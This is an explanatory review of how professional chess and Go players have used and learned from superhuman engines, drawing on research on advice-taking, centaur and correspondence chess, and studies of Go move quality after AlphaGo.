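# How professional Go and chess players learned from superhuman engines

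## What do engines tell a player, and how do experts usually treat such advice?

An engine is a computer program that chooses and evaluates moves in chess or Go. The strongest engines in both games are superhuman, meaning that they reliably beat the best human players, and professionals now prepare for tournaments by studying positions with them. Tournament rules forbid engines during play, so players must rely on what they learned beforehand. Choi, Kang and colleagues found in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2025) that professional Go players' unaided moves improved after superhuman engines became public. Research on advice gave little reason to expect this improvement, because experts in other fields have often made poor use of algorithms whose judgment was better than their own.

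### The two games and their professionals

Chess is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. Each side has sixteen pieces of six kinds, and each kind moves differently. A player wins by attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. Many games between strong players end in a draw.

Go began in China at least 3,000 years ago. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more territory wins. Black moves first, so White receives a few bonus points. Choi and colleagues estimate that Go has about 250¹⁵⁰ possible games, compared with 35⁸⁰ for chess. These figures are roughly the number of choices per turn raised to the number of turns.

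Go professionals hold a licence from a national association, which they usually earn as teenagers through a hard qualifying system. China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each hold more than ten major tournaments a year. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, who ranked first in the world in 2020, won about $920,000 in prizes that year. Chess has no licence, and its highest title is grandmaster, which the international federation awards for life to players who reach a rating of 2500 and achieve grandmaster-level results in several tournaments.

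Both games measure strength by Elo rating, a number computed from results. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises it to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. Players gain points when they score above expectation and lose points when they score below it. Rating differences are meaningful only within one pool of players, so a chess rating of 2800 can't be compared with a Go rating of 3800, which is about where Choi and colleagues place the best human Go players. Older Go programs scored below 2000 on that scale, and recent engines score far above 4000. With a gap of 800 points, the weaker side is expected to win one game in a hundred.

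### What appears on the screen

To study a position, a player loads it into the program and runs the engine. In Go, the engine marks several candidate moves in different colours, each with a win rate, which is its estimate of the player's chance of winning after that move. Suppose the engine estimates 52.4% for one move, 52.1% for a second and 44.0% for the move the player chose in last week's game. The first two are nearly equal. The third lowered the player's estimated chance of winning by more than eight percentage points compared with either alternative, and the player now knows on which turn the loss occurred. Clicking on a move shows the best replies to it. Shin told an interviewer in 2019 that he had worked this way since 2017, looking at the suggested moves, reviewing other positions and using the engine to predict what opponents would play early in the game.

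Chess engines usually score a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn; a knight is worth about 300. The engine prints the main line beside each score, which is the sequence of moves it calculates as best for both sides. The table gives an example from a common opening, after each side has advanced the pawn in front of its king two squares and brought out a knight. The scores are invented but realistic in size.

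| White's candidate move | Score in centipawns | Main line |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop to b5 | +30 | Black's knight to f6; White castles; knight takes the pawn on e4 |
| Pawn to d4 | +15 | Pawn takes pawn; knight takes pawn; Black's other knight to f6 |
| Knight takes the pawn on e5 | −190 | Knight takes knight; pawn to d4; Black's knight to g6 |

In the last row, which is the most instructive, White's knight captures a pawn, Black takes the knight, and White's next move drives Black's knight away without regaining the lost piece. A player has to work out from the moves that the capture was a mistake, and why, because the screen shows no written explanation.

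### Where the numbers come from

Every engine searches through possible continuations and evaluates the positions it reaches. A traditional chess engine tries each move, each reply, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the end, then works backwards, assuming both sides always choose their best move. It saves time by skipping branches that cannot change the result. This method made chess engines superhuman, but in Go, which has about 250 choices a turn and no simple count of material to go by, it produced programs of amateur strength.

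KataGo, an engine that many Go professionals use, judges positions with a trained neural network. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes what the network produces for any position: a probability for each possible next move, which is high for moves that look promising, and a win rate.

The search then makes many passes through the tree of continuations, each starting from the position on the board. At every step, the program picks a move that has done well in earlier passes, or one that the network rates as promising but the program has rarely tried. When a pass reaches a new position, the network estimates the win rate there, and the program adds this estimate to the average for every position along the path. After thousands of passes, most of them go through the strongest moves. The engine displays those moves with their average win rates, and shows the most visited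 path after each one as its main line.

KataGo's network learned from games that the engine played against itself. Training pushed the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search had settled on, and its prediction of the winner towards the actual winner. A search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so each round of training improves the network, which then makes the next search stronger. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, reports that the program added random noise to the probabilities for the first move of each search to help it discover unexpected moves. Even without any search, the trained network plays at a level competitive with top professionals.

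The network learned its win rates from games between two copies of an engine, so a figure of 70% estimates a player's chance of winning if both sides continue to play like the engine. A human who cannot find the next five moves may have a much lower chance.

### Measuring how far people move towards advice

Psychologists have a standard way to measure how people use advice when the answer is a number. A person makes an estimate, sees the advice, and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is

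(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone first estimates 40, is advised 60 and settles on 45, they have moved 5 of the 20 points towards the advice, which is a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it.

How much weight a person should give advice depends on the adviser. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that someone advised by one randomly chosen peer should generally average the two opinions, giving the advice a weight of 0.5, but that people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way toward it. The shortfall can grow when the adviser is better. In one of their experiments, some participants received a guess from one person in a pool of 314, while others received the output of an algorithm based on all 314. The second group should have adopted the advice outright, a weight of 1, but gave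 it an average weight of 0.34, compared with 0.24 in the first group.

A low weight can come from quite different habits. Suppose the true answer is 60, a person's first estimate is 40, and the adviser says either 60, which is right, or 20, which is badly wrong. The weights below are invented.

| Pattern | Weight on good advice | Weight on bad advice | Error after good advice | Error after bad advice |
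|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate discounting | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16 | 24 |
| Selective reliance | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 | 22 |
| Blanket deference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 40 |

Without advice, the error is 20. If half of the advice is bad, the average error stays at 20 whether a person discounts all of it or always defers to it, but falls to 13 if they rely on it selectively. If nine pieces of advice in ten are good, the average error is 16.8 with discounting, 5.8 with selective reliance and 4 with deference. When an adviser is nearly always right, as a superhuman engine is, a person can do very well without judging the advice, so a good result doesn't show that they were selective.

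The average weight also hides whether a person is selective. Over equal numbers of good and bad items, the selective person's mean weight is 0.45, the same as that of someone who gives every item 0.45. An experiment has to record the weights on good and bad advice separately to distinguish these two people.

The measure does not carry over directly to chess or Go, because a move is not a number that can fall between two others. Studies of choices usually count how often people switch to the recommended option. A player who studies with an engine and then competes without it is learning from the engine rather than taking its advice.

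### What experiments on experts have found

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) sums up the usual view that experts tend to discount even superior recommendations in favour of their own judgment, while novices tend to follow poor ones. Much of the support for the claim about experts comes from the fourth experiment in *Algorithm appreciation*.

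For that experiment, Logg and colleagues recruited 70 national security professionals, most of them employees or contractors of the US government, and 301 lay people from an online work platform. Everyone estimated a man's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. After each first answer, participants saw advice and could revise their answer. The advice was the same number for everyone, but it was labeled as coming either from an algorithm or from other people.

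Lay people gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, as they had in the paper's earlier experiments. In the first of those, which used the same photograph, they gave advice a weight of 0.45 when it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from people. The professionals gave advice less weight than lay people did, by 0.60 standard deviations. They discounted it heavily under both labels, giving it less than the 0.30 that is usual in such studies.

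The paper measures accuracy with the Brier score, an error measure that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2. Professionals were about as accurate as lay people when the advice was labelled as human, but less accurate when it was labelled as an algorithm's, because lay people moved further towards the algorithm's advice. This does not mean that the advice made the professionals' forecasts worse than their own first estimates.

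The experiment shows that the professionals gave the advice little weight on average, but not that they discounted good and bad advice alike. Logg and colleagues meant to give everyone good advice and did not deliberately vary its quality, but some of it proved more accurate than the rest. The advice of 20% on Tesla turned out well (the company sold 76,230 cars, for a Brier score of 0.08), while the advice of 12% on cyber sanctions turned out badly, since the event happened two days before the deadline (1.55). One question of each sort is too few to establish a pattern, and a forecast of 12% can be reasonable even if the event occurs. The professionals also had no way to check the advice when they received it. The result is not specific to algorithms, since the professionals resisted human advice as well.

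A newer experiment does isolate the effect of a result coming from an algorithm. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection. Each physician estimated the chance of a bacterial infection, received a test result, and estimated again. Some results came from a dipstick, a routine urine test, and others from an AI tool with the same stated accuracy. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third of them largely ignored the AI.

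The physicians also missed that the AI's positive and negative results differed in strength. On the accuracy figures the paper cites for the dipstick, a positive result roughly doubles the odds of infection and a negative one cuts them to about a third, so a negative result should change a physician's judgment more, and with the dipstick it did. With the AI, physicians reacted about correctly to positive results but too little to negative ones, and they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. This is closer to indiscriminate discounting than anything in the 2019 experiment, though here physicians failed to distinguish strong evidence from weak rather than right advice from wrong.

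Results across medicine as a whole are less uniform. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, ten of which tested whether expertise affects how clinicians act on AI advice. Experts followed the advice less often than non-experts in five of those ten, and the other five found no clear relationship. Two studies in the review found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice, but selective reliance also requires following correct advice.

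*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) includes counts that help show how often experts accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Three professors of ear medicine and ten residents diagnosed 100 images, first alone and then, three months later, with the output of a model that was right on 95 of them. The professors' first diagnosis differed from the model's in 76 cases. They accepted the model's answer in 50 of these, and it was right in 48. They rejected it in the other 26, and in 11 of those their own answer was right, so the model's was wrong. The professors therefore followed the model in 48 of the at most 63 disagreements where it was right, and in two of the at least 13 where it was wrong. They relied on it selectively, but the evidence is thin, because it covers only three professors and the model was wrong on only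 five images.

The professors were more selective about the model's advice than the senior residents, who accepted its answer in 84% of disagreements. But with the model's help, the professors reached only 89.7% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for the senior residents. The professors had rejected at least as many correct recommendations as wrong ones.

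## What happened when people played chess against engines and alongside them?

Chess players had no reason to defer to an engine until it could beat them, and the best players were convinced only after almost thirty years of matches. In 1977 the American company Fidelity Electronics began to sell the Chess Challenger, a home chess computer that a competent club player could beat easily. In 1985 Garry Kasparov, soon to be world champion, played 32 different chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game. He opens a 2010 essay with this event, and a reply in the newsgroup thread *Garry Kasparov reviews "Chess Metaphors"* (Dur, 2010) reproduces the text.

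### Matches on equal terms

In 1988 Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game. Kasparov won both games of a match against it the next year. IBM then developed its successor, Deep Blue, which played Kasparov in a six-game match in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game and became the first computer to beat a reigning champion at normal tournament speed. Kasparov recovered to win the match 4–2, so players could still believe that a champion would find a machine's weaknesses within a few games.

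Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in their rematch in New York in May 1997. According to Rough Type's *The master and the machine*, Kasparov arrived confident and grew more so after winning the first game, but a series of strong moves by Deep Blue in the second rattled him. He resigned that game, though analysts later found he could have drawn it. He suspected that people had helped the machine, and IBM never gave him another match.

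AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that beating Kasparov in 1997 did not make Deep Blue the stronger player overall. The one-point margin was weak evidence because it could easily have been luck. If two equal players draw half their games on average, as Kasparov and Deep Blue did in that match, each will win about 39% of their six-game matches and about 23% will be tied.

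The next few matches fitted the doubters' view that engines calculated better than people but planned worse, and that a strong player could tell which positions called for calculation and which for planning. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in Bahrain. He won two games by playing quietly for long-term advantages that lay beyond the program's search. Kasparov drew two matches in 2003, 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with X3D Fritz.

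That view became hard to hold within three years. In June 2005 Hydra, a machine in Abu Dhabi with 32 processors, played six games against Michael Adams, Britain's top grandmaster. It led 2½–½ at the halfway point (ChessBase, 2005) and won 5½–½. Kramnik lost 4–2 to a newer Deep Fritz in late 2006 without winning a game, and nobody has staged a major match on equal terms since. *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess* (Juul, 2010) quotes Kasparov as writing that such duels "held little interest" before 1994 or after 2004. The change came much faster in Go, with AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol in March 2016.

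In a later, less formal match, the American grandmaster Andrew Tang played an early version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural-network engine that follows the methods of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that he scored 4 points out of a possible 44, with the engine running on one ordinary graphics card. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating difference of 400 points.

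### Games at odds

Once the outcome of equal matches was no longer in doubt, organisers turned to odds games, an old form of handicap in which the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion who had advised IBM on Deep Blue in 1997, played odds matches against the engine Rybka in 2007–08 and against Komodo in 2017. Recent odds games have mostly been against versions of Leela.

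An ordinary engine's search assumes that the opponent will find the best replies, so an engine that is a knight down has little reason to prefer a confusing position to a simple one. In March 2024 the Czech grandmaster David Navara comfortably beat a version of Leela that used a standard network and that its operators had adjusted to treat the opponent as weaker. By December the operators had a network trained specially for odds games, and Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, lost to it heavily. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) credits the new network with the improvement.

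| Date | Opponent | Leela plays without | Time for the human | Human's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | A knight | Fast games | 6 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | A knight | Fast games | 1 win, 7 draws, 6 losses |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | A knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2 wins, 5 draws, 1 loss |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | ½ point from 9 games |
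| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Its queen, against an opponent without a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 20 points to 14 |

Thinking time matters a great deal. Benjamin, rated 2473, won his slow match, while Caruana, the world number two, lost badly at the same odds in blitz (very fast chess) a day later. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the Leela odds programs, reported both results in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimated that at slow time limits a fair opponent would need a rating of about 2400 when Leela gives a rook and about 2600 when it gives a knight. The first figure rests on only 31 games, and many of the players were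 teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength.

Even the best players seem to underestimate how well the engine plays with less material. Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight, then another 9½–4½ with an extra rook. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. In the queen-for-knight challenge, masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Xiong won more games than he lost.

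All these players started from positions that any engine would score as winning for them. In Jerusalem, nobody with an extra rook won with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. A player can fully trust the engine's evaluation and still be unable to find the moves that justify it.

### Centaur chess

Someone who plays every move an engine recommends will do exactly as well as the engine. In centaur chess, where players may consult engines during the game, a human can improve on the engine's play only by directing its analysis to the right positions or by rejecting its choice when it is wrong. Centaur results are therefore a test of selective reliance, but a rough one, because game records include the moves the team played but not the moves its engine recommended.

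Kasparov became interested in playing with a computer because he wanted his own ideas checked. In ChessBase's *The Sunday treat*, he recalls an attacking move he had considered against Viswanathan Anand and says that with a computer he could have given the full line within five minutes and had the confidence to play it. He tried the format against Veselin Topalov at León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had an hour a game and the program Fritz 5, and the six games ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. Teeming Multitudes (2010) quotes his explanation that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games between two people can't establish much, but the explanation is plausible because Topalov used Fritz mainly to defend.

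The first PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament, held online in 2005, was open to any combination of people and computers. Hydra's operators entered two machines, and ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that neither reached the quarter-finals, in the same month that Hydra was beating Adams decisively. One engine reached the knockout stage without human help, but a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winning team, ZackS, which Kasparov had been rumoured to be behind, as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs with US ratings of 1685 and 1398 who used three computers.

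The popular belief that a human with a machine beats a machine alone comes largely from Kasparov's account of this event. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes his conclusion that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The tournament gives some support to both claims. But it was one event with a short knockout, and nobody entered the amateurs' three computers on their own for comparison.

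Better evidence comes from all eight PAL/CSS tournaments, which ran until 2008. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, used the engine Stockfish 4 to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Stockfish 4 came out five years after the last tournament, so no team could have consulted it. If people had added nothing, freestyle teams should have taken about half of the top 100 places. They took 85 when Regan ranked performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's first choice, but slightly less than half when he ranked them by average error per move. The engine performances with the lowest error came mostly from matches with longer thinking times than the freestyle teams had, which put the teams at a disadvantage in the second ranking.

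Engines were already catching up before the series ended. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that a 32-processor machine playing on its own finished first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament, in June 2007. Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of Rybka, won the final. Chow (2010) objected to Kasparov's essay on these grounds in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*. The 2005 event took place two years before Rybka first won the world computer championship, and the amount a person could contribute had been shrinking ever since.

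The economist Tyler Cowen, who had used freestyle chess as a model for future work, accepted much of this in *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). He listed four things that a person could do for an engine:

- cut off unpromising lines so that the engine searches better ones;
- notice where two engines disagree and have both look deeper;
- decide when a move deserves more time;
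- prepare a trap for an opponent whose engine follows a known set of openings.

Most of these become harder as engines improve. Disagreement between engines is still useful, but a person has to search further to find it and then has less idea which engine to trust. A player in the 1990s could know to overrule Deep Blue when pawns were blocked, because it handled those positions badly, but there is no such rule for choosing between two nearly perfect engines. Cowen reported that some computer-chess enthusiasts thought that by 2013 people no longer added anything in 90-minute games, though they still did with a day for each move.

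In 2017 Kasparov still said that a centaur with the right operator could beat the strongest machines. That year an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third. The popular claim that centaurs beat engines was probably true of games lasting an hour or two between 2005 and 2008, but later results at that speed don't support it.

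### The same players in three kinds of tournament

If centaurs needed someone who knew when the engine was wrong, strong chess players should have made the best partners. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) tested this by studying 112 people who had played in centaur or engine tournaments, along with their conventional games from 2000 to 2017. In engine chess, as the paper defines it, people choose and tune the program beforehand, but the engine then plays without them. The players came from 39 national federations and had an average rating slightly above 1800, while their engines averaged 3155.

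The paper models the result of each game as a win, a draw or a loss. For wins, the equation has the form

ln(P(win) / P(draw)) = a + b × (player's rating) + other factors,

and a second equation does the same for losses. The other factors include the opponent's rating, who has the white pieces, and the time limit. A positive b means that stronger players win more often, where they might otherwise have drawn.

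| Kind of tournament | Games | b for winning | p-value | b for losing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4,929 | 0.0048 | below 0.0001 | −0.0040 | below 0.0001 |
| Centaur | 905 | 0.0001 | 0.80 | −0.0009 | 0.04 |
| Engine | 122 | −0.0208 | 0.60 | −0.0273 | 0.78 |

An extra 100 rating points multiplies the odds of winning rather than drawing by 1.62 (e^0.48) in conventional chess, but by only 1.01 in centaur chess. In centaur chess, 100 points still cut the odds of losing rather than drawing by about 9%. Krakowski and colleagues call this effect negligible, but it grew to about 15% when they also controlled for engine strength, which they could do in 499 games. Stronger players may have been slightly better at avoiding losses.

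A player's earlier record in centaur chess did predict centaur wins (b = 0.0216, p = 0.0001). Players whose record was one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win, and the result barely changed when the researchers controlled for the number of centaur games played. So some people were reliably better at centaur chess than others, though part of their advantage may have been faster computers, which an engine's rating reflects only loosely.

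The paper's abstract describes these new abilities as unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. The negative relation appears only in engine chess, where nobody chooses a move during the game. It is based on 84 games and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (b = −0.0602, p = 0.063). The model compares players with themselves over time, so the result suggests that people's engine-chess records fell as their own ratings rose, not that stronger players did worse than weaker ones. The same test found no clear relation for centaur chess (p = 0.34).

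Chess skill may stop mattering in centaur games because the engine is nearly always right when a player disagrees with it about a move. Human and engine ratings are only roughly comparable, but players rated 2000 and 2200 are both about a thousand points weaker than the program. The engine also prevents most of the errors that usually decide games. Serious mistakes, as judged by Stockfish 10, were only 0.16 times as frequent in centaur games as in conventional ones, and the share of draws rose from 39% to 54%.

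The remaining opportunities required a different kind of knowledge, such as how an engine's settings affect its play or which opposing programs have weaknesses. The researchers found biographical details for 12 of the 20 people who had won centaur or engine tournaments. Ten of them had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average rating was 1994.

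Strong players giving up the format may also explain the result. The average rating in centaur tournaments fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014. Krakowski and colleagues checked the years 2005 to 2008 separately and found the same pattern, so departures alone do not explain it. They couldn't tell whether stronger players overruled their engines more often, or with worse judgment, because they had no record of the engines' advice.

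### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess is the most favourable setting left for a person who needs time to improve on an engine. The international federation (ICCF) allows engines, and players in the 2020–2022 world championship final had 50 days for every ten moves. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* records 119 draws in 136 games. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and only four of the 120 games that didn't involve him had a winner. Jon Edwards of the United States won the title on tie-break with two wins and 14 draws. He admits in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) that one of those wins came from a clerical error. By comparison, Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses.

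The draw rate in correspondence chess has kept rising. In *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (2021), a forum discussion, one participant put it above 95% among the strongest players, while another saw no upward trend among the lowest rated, many of whom probably played without engines. In *Not all draws are the same* (2025), Nickel puts the rate at around 98% for many tournaments. A contributor to *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) said during that final that he would not be surprised if the only win came from somebody miscopying the engine's move.

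A 98% draw rate limits how much one competitor can gain over another. A player who drew 98% of games and won the rest would score 51%, which corresponds to a lead of 7 Elo points. Any skill people bring to these tournaments hardly ever produces wins against opponents with similar tools.

A high draw rate among centaurs doesn't show that the people add nothing, because draws become more common whenever both sides make fewer mistakes, with or without engines. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 title match had a winner, compared with under 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. If good play from the starting position leads to a draw, as most experts think, two centaurs will draw whether or not the people help. Comparing centaurs with engines playing alone, on the same hardware and with the same time, would show whether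 they do.

Differences in strength can also fail to show up in ordinary games. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) reports that the final of the main engine championship in April 2026 ended 59–41, a gap of about 63 Elo points. The organisers set unbalanced openings to prevent constant draws. The ICCF has begun a trial with similar openings, which Uski discusses with other forum members in *ICCF tries to value draws*. Nickel's own experiment, a 78-game tournament that began in November 2025, gives more credit for a draw to the side that finishes with more material.

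Edwards believes that until recently people could still improve on engines' evaluations. In one game he rejected the continuation that engines of the time favoured, because he saw that it led to an ending he could not win despite an extra pawn. He played a rook move instead and won a different ending. He says that evaluation was beyond the engines of the time. Since neural-network engines arrived, the only hope he has found is slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns. He tried it in the world final against Sergey Osipov, where he planned to lure a black pawn forward step by step and then attack on the other side of the board. By his calculation, the next step needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. He tried another way through, but Osipov held the draw.

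## Did professional Go players make better moves after AlphaGo?

Chess engines took almost thirty years to catch up with the world champion, but Go professionals had hardly any warning that engines would overtake them. Choi and colleagues note that Lee Sedol and other experts expected Lee to win all five games of his match against DeepMind's AlphaGo in March 2016. He lost 4–1, and within two years anyone could download a superhuman engine.

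| Date | Event | What professionals could study |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | Game records |
| Winter 2016–17 | AlphaGo plays leading professionals online and wins every game | Game records |
| February 2017 | The Go program Leela gains a neural network like AlphaGo's | A working engine |
| May 2017 | DeepMind publishes 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself, then retires it | Game records |
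| 25 October 2017 | Leela Zero, a free open-source engine, comes out | A working engine, soon with tools that display its analysis |
| 2019 | KataGo appears | A working engine |

Researchers disagree about which date marks the change. Choi and colleagues choose February 2017 because they regard the updated Leela as the first public engine stronger than the best human. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) gives more weight to October 2017. The Korean Go association and the national team later trained with Leela Zero.

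None of these programs came from the Go world. Leela's developer, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, had no interest in playing Go and wanted to understand how deep learning worked. This makes the history easier to interpret, because the engines were not a response to a change already under way among professionals.

### Seventy years of openings

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found most of the improvement there. In every position KataGo chose a move of its own, and the researchers compared its win rate with that of the move the professional had played. They call the result the Decision Quality Index:

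100 − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo gives Black a 51.0% chance of winning after its own choice and 48.5% after the move Black played, the gap is 2.5 percentage points and the move scores 97.5. The index compares only the moves available at that moment, so a player who finds KataGo's move scores 100 even in a losing position. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice.

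The researchers took each player's median score for each year and estimated how much better or worse play was each year than in 1950, after adjusting for differences between players. This in effect compares the same players from year to year, with overlapping careers linking the 1950s to the present, so an influx of talented newcomers could not produce a rise by itself.

They had expected gradual progress, but the line stayed almost flat for 66 years. The first ten moves seem to have improved slightly in the 1980s and then slipped back. After 2016 and 2017, the line rose steeply. According to a news report quoted in the forum thread *AI makes humans better*, the yearly figure stayed between −0.2 and 0.2 points until 2015 and averaged about 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. In the paper's separate model of individual moves, the estimated rise is 0.6 points for ordinary moves and higher for novel ones.

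The band around the line in the graph shows how uncertain the average is, not the gap between the best and worst players. The essayist Henrik Karlsson misread it and wrote that within a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest had been before AlphaGo. He later added a correction after the writer Gwern pointed out the mistake.

### The first thirty moves, 2015 to 2019

Choi and colleagues covered a shorter period in more detail. They used Leela Zero to evaluate the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games involving 1,241 professionals, a total of 749,190 moves, which took about three months of computation. For each player in each game, they averaged the gap between the win rates of the player's move and the engine's over the player's 15 moves.

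They then compared games before and after February 2017, adjusting for the player and the opponent. The table's levels for errors and for the worst mistake are calculated from the changes the paper reports.

| Average per player, first 30 moves | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the engine's move, in percentage points | 2.47 | 1.71 | −30.5% |
| Number of errors | 0.16 | 0.11 | −33.7% |
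| Size of the worst mistake, in percentage points | 6.5 | 5.1 | −21.9% |

An error here is a move that leaves the player's win rate at least ten percentage points lower than it was after their previous move. The worst mistake is the move with the largest drop, even if that drop is under ten points. Professionals rarely made errors in the opening even before engines, about one every six games, and afterwards they made about one every nine.

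The average gap fell by 0.756 points per move, which adds up to about 11 points over 15 moves. If a professional who opened at the old standard played one who opened at the new standard, starting from an even position, then by move 31 the engine would estimate the old-standard player's chance of winning at about 39%.

The average also hides a steady climb. Before February 2017, move quality was improving by only 0.007 points a quarter. In a model that allows for this trend, the gain beyond it is

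0.116 × q − 1.007,

where q counts the quarters from the start of 2015. That gives 0.15 points in the spring of 2017 (q = 10) and 1.31 points at the end of 2019 (q = 20). Gradual improvement is what one would expect if people were learning from a new source over several years. Because the model fits a straight line, it can't show whether the pace changed when Leela Zero came out.

### Who improved most

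A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of engines from that of anything else that changed in 2017. Choi and colleagues had no record of which players used an engine or how much, so they compared two age groups that probably differed in their use. They divided the players at the median age in February 2017, about 27, and subtracted the older group's improvement from the younger group's. If new tournament rules had improved everyone's moves equally, for instance, the subtraction would remove that effect.

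The younger players improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than the older ones, depending on which other factors the model included. The gap between the two groups had been steady over the two years before the release. When the players are split into thirds by age, the youngest third improved by 0.34 points more than the oldest, and the middle third by 0.25 points more than the oldest. Moves improved most in games between two young players and least in games between two older ones.

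Older players used engines too, so the difference between the groups probably understates how much engines helped younger players. The comparison also doesn't explain the difference. Younger players may have spent more hours with the engines, trusted them more or learned faster from the same amount of study.

Players at every skill level improved, and weaker players improved more. The top tenth closed up to 44.8% of their gap to the engine, and the bottom fifth closed up to 49.3%. The weaker players also started further behind, so they gained more in points. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest one reason to expect this. Before engines, highly ranked players had the advantage of discussing the latest strategies with each other, but now a low-ranked player can study with an engine stronger than any of them. They also suggest that stronger players could benefit more, since they may better understand an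 engine's odder moves.

Reporting from the Go world is consistent with the narrower gap. In a forum post, *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, Graham quotes a magazine feature which found that engines had brought players closer together and had greatly improved training for women. In shogi, or Japanese chess, *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity* (2022) similarly found, using professionals' results from 1968 to 2019, that the spread of AI reduced differences in performance between players of the same age. That study measured performance by wins and losses, so it did not depend on an engine's evaluation of the moves.

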